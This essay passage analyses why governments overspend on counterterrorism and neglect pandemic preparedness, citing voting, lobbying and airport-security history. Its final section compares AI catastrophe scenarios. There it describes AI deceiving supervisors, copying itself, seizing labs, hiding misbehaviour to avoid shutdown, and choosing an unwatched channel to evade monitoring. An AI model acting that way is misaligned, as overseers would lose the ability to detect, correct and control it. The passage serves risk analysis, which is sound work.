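The waste grows as terrorists gain more options. If they could also attack a shopping centre and do $480 million of harm, guarding the trains would cost $50 million and avert only $20 million of harm. That is overreaction, but voters who care about security would still demand the guards, because the government would otherwise spend the money on favours. Bueno de Mesquita finds that the problem is worst when terrorists have many tactics to choose from and when governments care less about preventing attacks than voters do. Voters could reduce it by giving politicians more reason to stay in office, for example by demanding less from the government in areas other than security.

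That second condition limits how much the model can explain. An official who badly wants to stop attacks will pay for intelligence work even if no voter hears of it, and $15 billion of the $75 billion a year in extra US domestic security spending went to intelligence. The model therefore fits airport screening better than it fits the whole budget. Although it can explain why intelligence gets too little money compared with guards, it doesn't show that total spending is too high, because every guard in the first version of the example is worth more than he costs.

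Visible defences are also hard to remove. The United States required all air passengers to take off their shoes from 2006, almost five years after the failed shoe bombing, and kept the rule until July 2025. An official who dropped it earlier would have spared each traveller a small nuisance, but would have been the obvious person to blame if a shoe bomber had then succeeded.

### Visible defences against disease

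During an outbreak, the same incentives produce visible defences against pandemics. In 2020 airports checked temperatures and shops put up plastic screens. From May 2020, New York closed its subway for several hours every night to disinfect trains, and full overnight service did not return for a year, although the virus spread mainly through the air. Passengers could see the cleaning more easily than they could judge the ventilation.

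Most of the useful defences against pandemics are out of sight between outbreaks. The federal government keeps the locations of its national medical stockpile secret, and a voter who visited a warehouse could not tell whether the masks had expired. People would notice the removal of an airport checkpoint the same day, but when officials let a stockpile run down, the shortage may appear ten years later under another government.

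Cleaning indoor air with better ventilation, filters and ultraviolet lamps could reduce the spread of many airborne infections, including ordinary colds, so people would benefit every winter even without a pandemic. But they wouldn't know which infections a filter had prevented. Responsibility is also divided among the thousands of landlords, employers and school boards that control the buildings, whereas a single federal agency is in charge of airport screening.

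Governments can make some of their preparation easier to see. Belgium passed a law in 2022 that provides for air-quality meters in public places, so that visitors can check the air. A president could open a vaccine factory in front of cameras. In the late 1990s, Project Impact, a programme run by the US emergency agency FEMA, gave selected communities $500,000 or $1 million each and involved local businesses and leaders in preparing for disasters. Between 1996 and 2000, the Democrats, who held the presidency, did 1.9 percentage points better in those counties than elsewhere, according to Healy and Malhotra. They call this only suggestive, since the chosen places may have differed in other ways.

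Pandemic preparation is therefore hard to see partly because of political choices. But politicians also have to want credit for it, and resentment of mandates and school closures has made pandemic policy less attractive to campaign on, even though that resentment need not extend to air filters and vaccine factories.

### Blame for attacks and for COVID-19

If fear of blame drives counterterrorism spending, voters should punish leaders after attacks, but the evidence that they do is mixed. Martin Gassebner, Richard Jong-A-Pin and Jochen Mierau studied about 800 elections in 115 countries between 1968 and 2002 and found that terrorism made governments more likely to lose office, especially after severe attacks. In Israel, Claude Berrebi and Esteban Klor found that an attack in a town within three months of an election raised the local vote for right-wing parties by 1.35 percentage points. That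 may reflect a wish for tougher policy more than a wish to punish the incumbent.

Spain is the best-known case of voters punishing a government after a terrorist attack. Bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed more than 190 people three days before the general election of March 2004, and the governing People's Party lost after leading in the polls. The economist José García Montalvo compared votes that Spaniards abroad had cast before the bombings with votes cast at home afterwards, and concluded that the attack had changed the result. But the government had blamed the Basque group ETA while evidence pointed to Islamist militants, and it had joined an unpopular war in Iraq. Voters may have punished it more for those decisions than for failing to stop the bombers.

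After a terrorist attack, the public can blame the attackers instead of the government. President Bush's approval in Gallup polls rose from 51 percent just before the attacks of 11 September 2001 to 90 percent about ten days later. His party gained seats in Congress in 2002, and he won re-election in 2004. George Tenet, who led the CIA when it failed to prevent the attacks, kept that job until 2004 and then received the Presidential Medal of Freedom.

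Officials may still have feared blame for the next attack more than for the last, because they could say that nobody had imagined 11 September but could not have said so about a second hijacking. This explanation is plausible and fits the slow removal of airport rules, but it is hard to test because the United States has not suffered another attack on that scale.

Voters punished some leaders for COVID-19 as well. Leonardo Baccini, Abel Brodeur and Stephen Weymouth found that President Trump lost more votes in 2020 in counties with more cases, and estimated that he would probably have won if there had been 5 percent fewer cases. To separate the effect of the disease from other differences between counties, they used the share of local workers in meat-processing plants, where the virus spread easily. The 5 percent figure depends on that method, but the result is good evidence that voters sometimes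 hold leaders responsible for a pandemic.

Voters could also credit governments for their handling of the pandemic. New Zealand's Labour Party won 50 percent of the vote in October 2020, after the country had largely kept the virus out. Voters usually can't see a harm that was averted, but in 2020 they could compare their own country's deaths with those abroad every day. The credit did not last, and Labour won only 27 percent three years later.

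In all these cases voters judged leaders on what they did after the virus arrived. Few asked who had let stockpiles shrink or surveillance programmes lapse in the 2010s. Boris Johnson's Conservatives did well in English local elections in May 2021, when Britain had one of the highest death tolls in Europe. Johnson fell from power the next year after scandals that included lockdown parties in Downing Street. The parties were easier to blame on him than Britain's pandemic plan, which dated from 2011.

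The influenza of 1918 suggests that blame also depends on whether anyone gives voters an account of the government's part in a disaster. The political scientists Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels found that American voters had punished presidents' parties for droughts and even for shark attacks in New Jersey in 1916. Yet the influenza, which killed over half a million Americans, had no discernible effect on the 1918 elections. Achen and Bartels argue that few people at the time thought of the epidemic as the government's responsibility. The wider research on disasters remains divided. In *The Electoral Consequences of Natural Disasters*, Taheri Hosseinkhani (2025) notes that some studies find that voters punish incumbents for damage, while others find that they reward relief.

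Blame for harm doesn't clearly give leaders more reason to spend on counterterrorism than on pandemic preparedness. Leaders have stayed in office after terrible attacks and lost elections during a pandemic. The two threats differ more in the credit leaders get when the feared disaster does not happen.

### The swine flu campaign of 1976

In February 1976 a young soldier at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, died of a new influenza virus that seemed related to the 1918 virus. Tests suggested it had infected more than 200 others at the base. On 24 March President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American, and Congress soon provided $135 million. When insurers refused to cover the vaccine manufacturers, the government took on most of the legal risk.

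Vaccinations began on 1 October. Within two weeks, three elderly people died after receiving injections at the same clinic in Pittsburgh. Investigators found no sign that the vaccine had killed them, but several states suspended their programmes. In the second half of November, doctors began to report cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, among vaccinated people. The government halted the campaign on 16 December, after more than 40 million people had received the vaccine. The virus never spread beyond Fort Dix, but the vaccine had caused roughly one extra case of the syndrome for every 100,000 people vaccinated, or about 400 in all, and around 30 people died.

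Early in 1977 the new Carter administration dismissed David Sencer, the head of the CDC, who had pressed for the 1976 swine flu vaccination campaign. Ford had lost the election in November, before the campaign ended, and the economy and his pardon of Richard Nixon probably hurt him much more than the campaign did. Thirty years later, Sencer still defended the decision to vaccinate.

The case for the 1976 swine flu vaccination campaign was better than its reputation suggests. In a study for the next health secretary, Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg reported that experts had privately put the chance of a pandemic at 2 to 20 percent. At 2 percent, a programme that caused 30 deaths would save lives on balance if it would prevent more than 1,500 deaths in the event of a pandemic. The 1957 influenza pandemic had killed at least 70,000 Americans.

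The government would have done better to make the vaccine, store it and wait to see whether the virus spread. Neustadt and Fineberg criticised officials for treating the decisions to manufacture and to vaccinate as one, with no set point at which to reconsider. Defenders of immediate vaccination feared that influenza would spread faster than clinics could vaccinate people. By the autumn, after months without a new outbreak, that fear was a weaker reason to go ahead.

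### The mild pandemic of 2009

The 2009 influenza pandemic was much milder than officials had feared. France ordered 94 million doses of vaccine but vaccinated fewer than 6 million people. The surplus vaccine and unused masks made the health minister, Roselyne Bachelot, a symbol of waste. Poland's health minister, Ewa Kopacz, refused to buy the vaccine, citing the manufacturers' terms and doubts about its safety. Many Poles praised her decision.

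The two ministers had to decide before anyone knew how severe the pandemic would be. Had the virus been deadlier, Bachelot would have looked wise and Kopacz reckless. Judging them by the outcome encourages later ministers to buy less, even when buying more is the better decision. In 2020, when French hospitals ran short of masks, commentators belatedly praised Bachelot's foresight, and she returned to government that July as culture minister.

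International officials faced criticism too. A committee of the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly accused the World Health Organization of causing needless alarm and wasting public money. In 2011, an independent review chaired by Fineberg found no evidence of wrongdoing and warned that the world was badly prepared for a severe pandemic. Later research put the worldwide death toll at more than 150,000, many times the number of laboratory-confirmed deaths, so the precautions were more justified than they had seemed. Some of the criticism was still fair, because one European vaccine caused narcolepsy, a lasting sleep disorder, in a small number of children and teenagers.

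In the United States, by contrast, much of the vaccine arrived after the autumn wave had peaked, and the public blamed the government for the shortage. Health officials can therefore attract blame for having too little vaccine as well as too much. But they bought vaccine in 2009 because people were already falling ill. Before an outbreak, no patients are complaining about a shortage, so the public can blame officials only for waste.

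### Why false alarms about terrorism cost less

The US government issued many terrorism warnings that were not followed by attacks. From 2002 to 2011 the Department of Homeland Security used a colour-coded threat scale, and it raised the level to orange, or "high", several times. In February 2003 officials advised households to keep duct tape and plastic sheeting in case of a chemical or biological attack. Comedians made fun of them, but Tom Ridge, the homeland security secretary, kept his job until he chose to leave in 2005. The sociologist Robb Willer found that warnings between 2001 and 2004 raised President Bush's approval by nearly three percentage points on average.

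One reason is that a false alarm about terrorism seldom looks false. When an attack doesn't come, officials can say that the warning made the terrorists change their plans, and sometimes that may be true. They couldn't explain the absence of an epidemic after the Fort Dix outbreak this way, because a virus doesn't react to warnings. The intelligence behind a terrorism warning is also usually secret, while doctors and journalists could count influenza cases themselves.

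A terrorism alert meant longer queues and police overtime but did little harm to any one voter, whereas the swine flu vaccine injured identifiable Americans who could sue the government. Counterterrorism also had victims. While investigating the 11 September attacks, the authorities detained 762 foreigners on immigration charges, most of whom had no link to terrorism. But the detainees couldn't vote, and many Americans had little sympathy for them.

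Officials are blamed for a false alarm about terrorism when people can check it and its consequences are severe. The Bush administration's warnings about Iraqi weapons proved false after the invasion, and the war killed thousands of American soldiers. Bush still won re-election in 2004, but the war was a major reason the Republicans lost Congress in 2006. In Britain, it permanently damaged Tony Blair's reputation.

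## Agencies, industries and who bears the cost

Agencies ask for money and legislators divide it, while companies, unions and local governments press for a share. Spending on terrorism and pandemics may follow these organised interests, and existing institutions, more closely than it follows public fear. The economist Mancur Olson explained in 1965 that such interests often win because a few people who each stand to gain a lot are more likely to organise than millions who each pay a little. A $100 million contract, for example, can transform a small company but costs each American about 30 cents.

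### The terrorism industry

Counterterrorism let large institutions such as the Pentagon, the FBI, police forces and defence contractors expand work they already knew how to do. In *Public opinion as a driver of the national security state*, Mueller (2023) cites two journalists who counted 1,074 federal organisations and almost 2,000 private companies working on counterterrorism by 2009. The government had created or reorganised at least 263 of those organisations after the 9/11 attacks. In *A False Sense of Insecurity?* (2004), Mueller had already described a "terrorism industry" that would nearly go out of business if the country stopped worrying, and so had every incentive to "keep the pot boiling".

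Pandemic preparedness has had weaker backing. The United States has roughly 3,000 local health departments, most of them small, and emergencies are a minor part of their work. The people saved by preparedness can't organise to defend it, because they never learn that it saved them. The drug industry spends more on lobbying in Washington than any other industry, but it earns far more from medicines that patients take every day than from vaccines the government may never use.

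Emergent BioSolutions is an exception that shows how an organised beneficiary can influence spending. It made the country's licensed anthrax vaccine and lobbied hard for it. *The New York Times* reported in 2021 that for most of the previous decade the national stockpile had spent nearly half of its annual budget of about $500 million on the company's anthrax vaccines, which left less for masks. Officials also regarded anthrax as a serious threat, so lobbying may not have been the only reason.

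Mueller now blames public fear more than the industry. He reports that about 40 percent of Americans worried at the end of 2001 that they or a relative might become a terrorism victim, and roughly the same share did in 2021, although officials' warnings and media coverage had become much rarer. If the industry had created the fear, the fear should have faded along with the warnings. Cato Unbound's *Fear Is the Health of the State* (2018) adds the example of the summer of 2001, when Americans panicked about sharks even though there was no shark-attack industry and officials tried to calm people down.

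The shark panic led only to a ban on feeding sharks, which cost little. No agency or contractor was ready to act on the fear, though the panic also lasted only a few months, hardly long enough to affect a budget. Even when fear lasts, frightened people seldom specify what the government should buy. Mueller concedes that the demand to "do something" about terrorism did not require officials to surround buildings with bollards.

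### When lobbying helps

Lobbying doesn't always make spending worse. *Politically influenced counterterrorism policy and welfare efficiency* (Bandyopadhyay and Sandler, 2022) models two countries that face the same terrorist group. Offensive measures, such as drone strikes on the group's camps, protect both countries, so each hopes the other will pay and together they do too little. Defensive measures, such as airport scanners, push some attacks onto the neighbour, so each country buys too many.

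There is some evidence for the second effect. *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (Bandyopadhyay and Sandler, 2023) reports that after American and other airports installed metal detectors in January 1973, hijackings fell sharply but other kinds of hostage-taking rose over the next three years.

The model then adds a contractor who offers the government political contributions. The government chooses the policy that maximises

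C + λW

where C is the contributions, W is the country's welfare and λ is the weight the government gives to welfare. Suppose that λ is 0.5, so that a dollar of contributions counts for as much as two dollars of welfare, and that the contractor will give $25 million for any of three purchases. Each purchase costs the country $100 million. The figures below are invented.

| Purchase | Harm averted at home | Effect on the neighbour | Net gain to the buyer | Net gain to both countries | Bought without lobbying? | Bought with lobbying? |
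|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone strikes | $60 million | $60 million less harm | −$40 million | $20 million | No | Yes |
| Airport scanners | $120 million | $60 million more harm | $20 million | −$40 million | Yes | Yes |
| More scanners | $90 million | $60 million more harm | −$10 million | −$70 million | No | Yes |

Lobbying leads the country to pay for strikes that leave it worse off but benefit the two countries together, and to buy a second set of scanners that harms both. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler show that when contractors lobby both governments, offensive measures can reach the best level for the two countries combined, but only if the contractors' owners are a small share of the population and λ has exactly the right value. If λ is any lower, the governments take too many offensive measures. Lobbying for defensive measures always adds to the existing excess of them.

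These results are theoretical, and nobody has measured how close real lobbying comes to the right value. US spending on drones rose from $36 million in 2001 to $2.9 billion in 2013. The four main manufacturers spent millions lobbying Congress, but two wars were also increasing demand.

As with the drone strikes, much of the benefit of stopping an outbreak at its source goes to other countries, so each country has reason to spend too little. Lobbying by vaccine and test makers might bring spending closer to the right level. This matters less for the United States, which would itself gain enough to justify much more preparedness.

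The same reasoning implies that countries should have done too little to attack al-Qaeda, yet the United States spent most of its counterterrorism money on the wars. One reason may be that the United States was al-Qaeda's preferred target. In the model, the preferred target does more of the fighting, and the other country can rely on it.

### Airlines before and after 2001

Airport security allows a better test, because the same companies lobbied the same government before and after the attacks. Until 2001 American airlines paid for passenger screening and had good reason to keep it cheap. Their contractors generally paid the minimum wage, and staff turnover at major airports averaged 126 percent a year in the late 1990s, according to Pasternak's *FAA, Airlines Stalled Major Security Plans* (2001). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had to promote the industry as well as regulate it.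 In *Three Recent FAA Aviation Security Regulations Failed to Adequately Protect Public*, the advocacy group Public Citizen counted fifteen people who lobbied for airlines in 2000 and had once worked in the White House.

Proposals for stricter security had followed each disaster. In 1988 a suitcase bomb destroyed a Pan Am airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, and killed 270 people. Two years later a presidential commission called the American system "seriously flawed", as Yeoman (2002) recounts in *Airline Insecurity*. When the commission suggested fingerprinting airport workers, the airlines' trade association hired William Webster, a former director of both the FBI and the CIA, to testify at a congressional hearing. Webster later said the checks would have taken too much time and money. In 1996 a second commission, under Vice President Al Gore, proposed matching every checked bag to a passenger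 on board. The airlines predicted long delays and persuaded the commission to settle for spot checks.

The 9/11 Commission described these pressures in its report. A longtime FAA security official told the commission that the airlines' approach to security rules was to "decry, deny and delay".

Government agencies, as well as airlines, were obstacles to tighter security. The airlines did not oppose the Gore commission's plan for computer profiling of all passengers, but Pasternak found that the FAA spent years on the rule. The Postal Service resisted screening parcels because delays might drive customers to its competitors. Machines that could check 225 bags an hour for explosives were checking fewer than 225 a day.

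The public was not asking for more aviation security either. Staff at the 9/11 Commission's *Public Hearing* (2004) cited a late-1990s poll in which 78 percent of respondents called poor maintenance a greater threat to airline safety than terrorism. Congress was working on a "passenger bill of rights" to improve service. FlightGlobal reported that the government still applied almost all of the Gore commission's recommendations to international flights. The Lockerbie bomb had destroyed an international flight, so the measures covered the kind of flight that people remembered being attacked.

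After 11 September it took ten weeks to overcome more than a decade of resistance. The airlines had the same lobbyists as before, so the change must have come from the attacks. Industry interests alone can't explain the change, but they did affect who paid. The new law made screening a federal job and capped the airlines' contribution at what they had spent on screening in 2000. Airline representatives had told Congress in 2001 that the industry spent about $1 billion a year on security, and officials inferred that screening accounted for $750 million of it. The airlines reported $319 million in screening costs once their fee depended on that figure.

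Federal auditors later estimated the true figure at about $448 million (GAO, *Aviation Fees*, 2005). The airlines' association replied that the $1 billion had been a rough guess covering every kind of security. In 2004 aviation security cost more than $3.7 billion. Passengers paid $1.8 billion of that through a ticket fee, taxpayers $1.6 billion, and the airlines less than a tenth. In 2014 Congress abolished the airlines' fee and raised the passengers' fee from $2.50 to $5.60. The aviation journalist Negroni heard that the airlines had dropped their opposition to the higher passenger fee in return.

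The attacks made strict airport screening politically possible, and its strongest opponents dropped their opposition once they no longer had to pay for it. Screening also gained defenders, including a workforce of tens of thousands, and a source of income that did not depend on Congress approving emergency money. Most pandemic programmes gained neither. Cleaner indoor air still faces the problem airport security had in 2000, because landlords and employers would have to pay for filters that mostly benefit other people.

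### Britain, Canada and Australia

In the first decade after the attacks, Britain, Canada and Australia each spent less than half as much as the United States on homeland security in proportion to their size, according to a 2011 book by Mueller and Stewart. Britain may nevertheless have faced a greater threat from within, according to Mueller. Politicians in those countries do not seem to have suffered for spending less, which suggests that governments have a good deal of freedom despite voters' fear. The United States has some of that freedom too. It let passengers carry short scissors again from 2005 and later stopped hiring air marshals, without a public outcry, according to the economics blog Conversable Economist.

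The comparison weakens the view that contractors and ministries set the budget. Britain has a powerful interior ministry and one of the world's largest arms industries, yet it spent much less than the United States. The simplest explanation is that no attack in any of the three countries approached the scale of 11 September. They could also rely on the Americans to pursue al-Qaeda, as Bandyopadhyay and Sandler's model would predict. The savings did not go into pandemic preparedness. Britain had an outdated plan in 2020, and Canada had let its stock of masks run down.

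In 1985 a bomb on an Air India flight from Canada killed 329 people, including 280 Canadian citizens. The bombing killed almost the same share of Canada's population as the 2001 attacks did of the US population, but Canada did not declare a war on terrorism. Mueller quotes the journalist Gwynne Dyer, who thought Canada lacked the means for such a war and that it would have been stupid anyway.

Canadians' view of the victims probably mattered as well. Most were of Indian descent, the aircraft fell into the sea off Ireland, and a public inquiry concluded in 2010 that the bombing had never properly entered the Canadian consciousness. An attack can kill many people without becoming salient. But this supports the salience explanation only if researchers can measure salience separately, through polls or news coverage, because otherwise "it was not salient" only restates that Canada did little.

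### Armstrong's caution

Institutional explanations have a similar weakness, because they can usually be adapted to explain the opposite outcome. Stuart Armstrong raises this concern in *Terrorist baby down the well*. He suspects that whether states overspend on a threat or neglect it depends more on history and the details of particular institutions than on any deep force.

The interests of agencies and industries could also explain the opposite spending pattern. If the United States had neglected terrorism and spent lavishly on pandemics, analysts would point to the drug industry's lobbyists, the hospitals in every congressional district and public trust in doctors. They would add that spies can't campaign in public for their budgets and that airlines fight every new security rule. Most of this is true of the real United States, and resistance from airlines did help to keep aviation security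 weak until 2001.

Comparing countries is unlikely to settle the question, because there are few of them and they differ in too many ways. It is more promising to compare programmes within one country that address the same threat. Public fear of that threat is roughly the same for each programme, so something else must explain any large difference in their budgets.

| US programme | Threat | Who received the money | What happened to it |
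|---|---|---|---|
| Airport screening | Terrorism | A permanent federal workforce | Kept for twenty-five years |
| Main homeland security grants to states | Terrorism | Every state government | Fell from about $1.7 billion in 2004 to under $300 million in 2012 |
| Anthrax vaccine | Deliberate release | One manufacturer | Took nearly half the stockpile's budget for most of the 2010s |
| Health preparedness grants | Any outbreak | Every state health department | Fell from $940 million in 2002 to $675 million in 2019 |
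| Tracking animal viruses | Natural outbreak | Scientists, many of them abroad | Funding ran out in 2019 |

The counterterrorism grants to states fell by more than 80 percent, far more than the health grants did, even though they had recipients in every state. Fear of terrorism therefore doesn't explain why funding for the screeners lasted and the grants did not. The programmes that lasted each had a single agency or company whose survival depended on the money. This suggests that a frightening event largely determines how much a government spends at first, while institutions have more influence over which spending survives.

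These five programmes are weak evidence, however, because they were chosen by someone who already knew what had happened to them, and Armstrong's warning applies to them too. A fair test would take every programme begun after 2001 against either threat and classify it by who received the money before looking at its later budgets. If organised interests matter most, programmes that paid a few concentrated recipients should have lasted longer, whichever threat they addressed. If fear matters most, budgets should have risen and fallen with public concern about each threat, as measured by polls, regardless of who received the money.

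## Which of these features AI catastrophe shares

In an AI catastrophe, AI systems or people using them cause mass death or a permanent loss of human control. Such a catastrophe could resemble a terrorist attack, an industrial accident or a slow political change, so how it compares with terrorism and pandemics depends on the form it takes.

### Five kinds of catastrophe

Terrorists might use AI to design a pathogen that they couldn't have made themselves. The attackers would be human, and people would dread both the attack and the disease. The public would blame the terrorists first and then the company whose AI had helped them, though investigators might struggle to establish how much the AI had helped. *AI Survival Stories*, a philosophical study by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne of how humanity might avoid destruction by AI, notes that the AI might only slightly strengthen a group that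 was already very powerful. People could then attribute the disaster to something other than AI. A government that did so would probably spend more on counterterrorism and leave AI companies alone.

A hostile state might use AI to shut down another country's power grid or to direct weapons against it. As with terrorism, the enemy would be human, and easy to blame if investigators could trace the attack. Fear of al-Qaeda led the United States to overspend on defences but gave it no reason to strengthen al-Qaeda, whereas a government that fears a rival state may build more powerful AI itself so as not to fall behind.

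AI systems might act against their makers' wishes, for example by deceiving their supervisors, copying themselves to other computers and seizing control of laboratories or weapons. Companies have already reported AI agents that exceeded their instructions, though none came close to causing a catastrophe.

An accident could also start in systems that depend on AI. If many hospitals, power companies or armed forces relied on the same model, one fault could affect them all at once. Most such accidents would fall well short of a catastrophe, but a false missile warning would be catastrophic if it started a nuclear war. Investigators would look for a cause, and the model's maker and the system's operator would probably blame each other.

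Finally, companies and governments might hand decisions to AI one at a time, because it does each job better or more cheaply, until people could no longer take them back. People disagree about whether this would be a catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues count it as an existential risk if humans can no longer make meaningful choices, but not if AI systems hold political power and leave people a good deal of freedom in their personal lives. Many people would still call permanent rule by machines a catastrophe.

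The entries for dread and salience in this table are judgements, based mainly on surveys about AI in general.

| Catastrophe | Human adversary? | Dread | Salience in 2026 | Whom people could blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorists use AI to make a weapon | Yes | High | Moderate, because people remember other attacks | The terrorists, then the AI's maker |
| A hostile state uses AI | Yes | High | Moderate, because people already fear war | The state, if investigators can trace the attack |
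| AI acts against its makers' wishes | No, but the AI may adapt as terrorists do | High among those who take it seriously | Low: many have heard of it but few give it priority | The maker, if anyone identifies the AI |
| An accident in systems that depend on AI | No | Moderate | Low until one happens | The maker and the operator |
| Humans gradually lose control | No | Low | Low for the outcome, high for some early signs | Nobody in particular |

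### Whether an AI can be an adversary

Strictly speaking, an AI can't be a human adversary, because that means a person or group of people. The entry is contested because an AI pursuing its own ends might still affect governments as terrorists do, by adapting to their defences and giving the public an enemy.

The best-known argument that AI would behave like an enemy comes from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Kraus (2025) reviews the book in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a chess program defends its pieces and lays traps as if it wanted to win, whether or not it feels anything. They argue that training an AI to succeed at difficult tasks also trains it to pursue goals, and that developers can't reliably choose which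 ones. A system far more intelligent than people might then have little reason to keep them alive, and would look for gaps in its safeguards as a hacker does.

Kraus objects that the book relies heavily on an analogy with evolution, which had no engineers to pause it, test the results and make changes. Training might also produce a bundle of inconsistent habits instead of one steady goal, and such a system would be bad at conspiring. For defence, though, an AI's ability to notice a safeguard and get round it matters more than whether it truly wants anything.

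Suppose an AI system could do serious harm through any of ten channels, such as email, payments or software updates, and its maker monitors nine of them. If failures are random, like faults in a machine, the monitoring catches 90 percent of them. If the AI can tell which channel is unwatched and uses it, the monitoring catches nothing. If it can tell half the time and otherwise picks at random, the monitoring catches 45 percent. Monitoring the tenth channel would then add 55 percentage points, compared with 10 if failures are random. When an AI can adapt, there is therefore a stronger case for monitoring every channel, or for work that takes effect before the AI can choose one, such as better training. Terrorists' ability to adapt similarly favours spending on intelligence work over guards.

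Unlike a terrorist, an AI has a maker that can examine it, test it in staged situations and switch it off. A government can require that company to show that its system is safe, which it could not do with al-Qaeda. But the company also has customers, lawyers and Washington lobbyists who can help it resist such a requirement.

An AI has no prior grievance either. Terrorist groups usually announce theirs, which helps them recruit but also helps the police find them. Cappelen and colleagues expect humans and AI to come into conflict because resources are scarce and humans plan to keep AI under control. One response they consider is cooperating with AI systems so that the systems would be happy to coexist with people. Threatening to punish an AI could backfire, since an AI that expected its maker to shut it down for misbehaving would have a reason to hide the misbehaviour.

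For now, Americans fear human enemies who use AI more than they fear AI itself. Anthropic (2026), which makes the AI system Claude, published a survey of 51,993 Americans from late 2025 in which more respondents worried about criminal use, surveillance and terrorism than about AI "going rogue". Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly found Americans much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI threatening humans.

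Some people seem to treat AI as an agent. *Suspicious of AI?*, a series of psychological studies that began with a survey of 300 people, found that those who saw AI as more autonomous were more likely to hold conspiracy beliefs about it. Even without an enemy behind it, AI may alarm people more than a virus would because a company made it, just as nuclear waste alarms people more than naturally occurring radon.

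An AI that resists control is an adversary to engineers, but most voters don't yet see it as one. Its ability to adapt is a sound reason to pay for safeguards, but it doesn't create the political support that a hated enemy does. Any support that did form might not last, because a company can withdraw a faulty model and say it has solved the problem, much as officials declared the COVID-19 pandemic over.

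### How much dread AI arouses

Extinction caused by AI would have every quality that defines dread. But the AI most people know is a program they open by choice and can close. Runaway AI could arouse far more dread than chatbots do, just as nuclear power arouses more than X-rays.

In *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues asked 300 Italian workers, about half of them in IT, to rate seven digital hazards on the psychometric scales, including generative AI, phishing, identity theft and internet browsing. Generative AI scored on the high side for dread, as most of the hazards did, and stood out as the least familiar. Yet the workers rated it and internet browsing as the least risky of the seven. The questionnaire defined AI as tools such as ChatGPT that produce text, images and video, so the ratings are poor evidence of how people perceive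 AI catastrophe.

Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024), in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, collected ratings of 1,004 sources of risk, including AI. A single combined score, which mostly captured dread, explained by far the most variation. It also correlated strongly (0.82) with how risky people thought each source was. Unlike in the older studies, novelty and unfamiliarity did not form a clearly separate score. AI's unfamiliarity may therefore be hard to separate from the dread it arouses.

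People who are more familiar with AI seem to worry less about it. In Anthropic's survey, 54 percent of people who used AI at work every day worried about job losses, compared with 70 percent of those who didn't use it at all. But this may be because people who already like AI use it more.

Both psychometric studies treated AI as one hazard, although dread probably differs greatly between the five catastrophes. People would probably dread an AI-designed pathogen as they dread Ebola. They would dread a gradual loss of control much less, because people would take most of the steps toward it voluntarily and it could happen without anyone dying.

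### Where extinction ranks among other worries

Americans appear either very worried or hardly worried about extinction from AI, depending on the question. Besides Quinnipiac, polls on this include YouGov (2025), YouGov (2026) and one by the magazine The Argument, reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026).

| Answer | Poll | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | 73% |
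| Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | YouGov, April 2026 | 45% |
| Think it likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | The Argument, May–June 2026 | 27% |
| Very concerned that AI will end the human race | YouGov, April 2026 | 18% |
| Put AI among the three likeliest causes of extinction | YouGov, August 2025 | 16% |
| Put AI among their own two top issues | The Argument, May–June 2026 | 6% |

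People can be concerned about extinction even if they think it very unlikely, so the higher figures don't show how probable people think it is. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that about two-thirds saw a moderate risk, but that figure doesn't show it either. When YouGov asked people to pick the most likely causes of extinction, fewer chose AI than nuclear war (55 percent), climate change (34 percent), pandemics (26 percent) or asteroids (22 percent).

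The 6 percent is the best measure of salience. A quarter of the voters in The Argument's poll thought extinction likely but did not put AI among their two top issues. Only about 2 percent thought extinction likely and also put AI in their top two, so most of those who gave AI priority must have had other reasons. The questions differ, but AI's salience in mid-2026 was much closer to terrorism's just before the 2001 attacks than just after them.

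People worry more about nearer harms. Of the 20 possible harms listed in Anthropic's survey, only three worried a majority of respondents: job losses (64 percent), people becoming unable to think for themselves (56 percent) and misinformation (52 percent). In a separate survey about technology in general, YouGov found 84 percent concerned about misinformation, 83 percent about privacy and 41 percent about the end of the human race.

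In YouGov's April poll, 57 percent were very concerned that AI would reduce human oversight of decisions, while 45 percent were very concerned about jobs. The table therefore gives gradual loss of control two entries for salience. However, many respondents may have been thinking of a computer rejecting a loan application rather than a permanent loss of control.

Warnings about extinction don't seem to distract people from these nearer harms, according to a 2025 study by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich. The study doesn't show that voters would still think about extinction if AI were also destroying millions of jobs.

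Public worry about AI was about the same in 2026 as in 2023, even though AI had become more capable. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37 percent in 2021 to 52 percent in 2023, and was still 52 percent in June 2026. In a 2023 YouGov poll of 20,810 adults, 46 percent were concerned that AI would end the human race, almost the same share as in April 2026.

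The parties may be starting to divide over AI risk. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern has risen from 42 to 61 percent among liberals since 2023, but went from 45 to 44 percent among conservatives. Partisan division weakened support for pandemic policy after 2020, and it could also weaken support for AI policy. But so far, 79 percent of Democrats and 68 percent of Republicans in Anthropic's survey want the government involved in developing and regulating AI.

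### Whom voters would blame

AI companies are easier to blame than anyone in a natural pandemic. In its April poll, YouGov asked who should be legally responsible if an AI produced content that encouraged people to harm themselves. About three-quarters held the company at least partly responsible, with 51 percent choosing both the company and the user and 23 percent choosing only the company. Another 19 percent chose only the user. Only 15 percent of the people Anthropic surveyed trusted AI companies to make decisions about the technology.

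After an AI disaster, people could blame the company responsible instead of the government, as they could blame the attackers after 11 September. This might make companies more careful, but it could make politicians less so. Lawsuits would do little to prevent the largest disasters, because a company can't pay more than it is worth.

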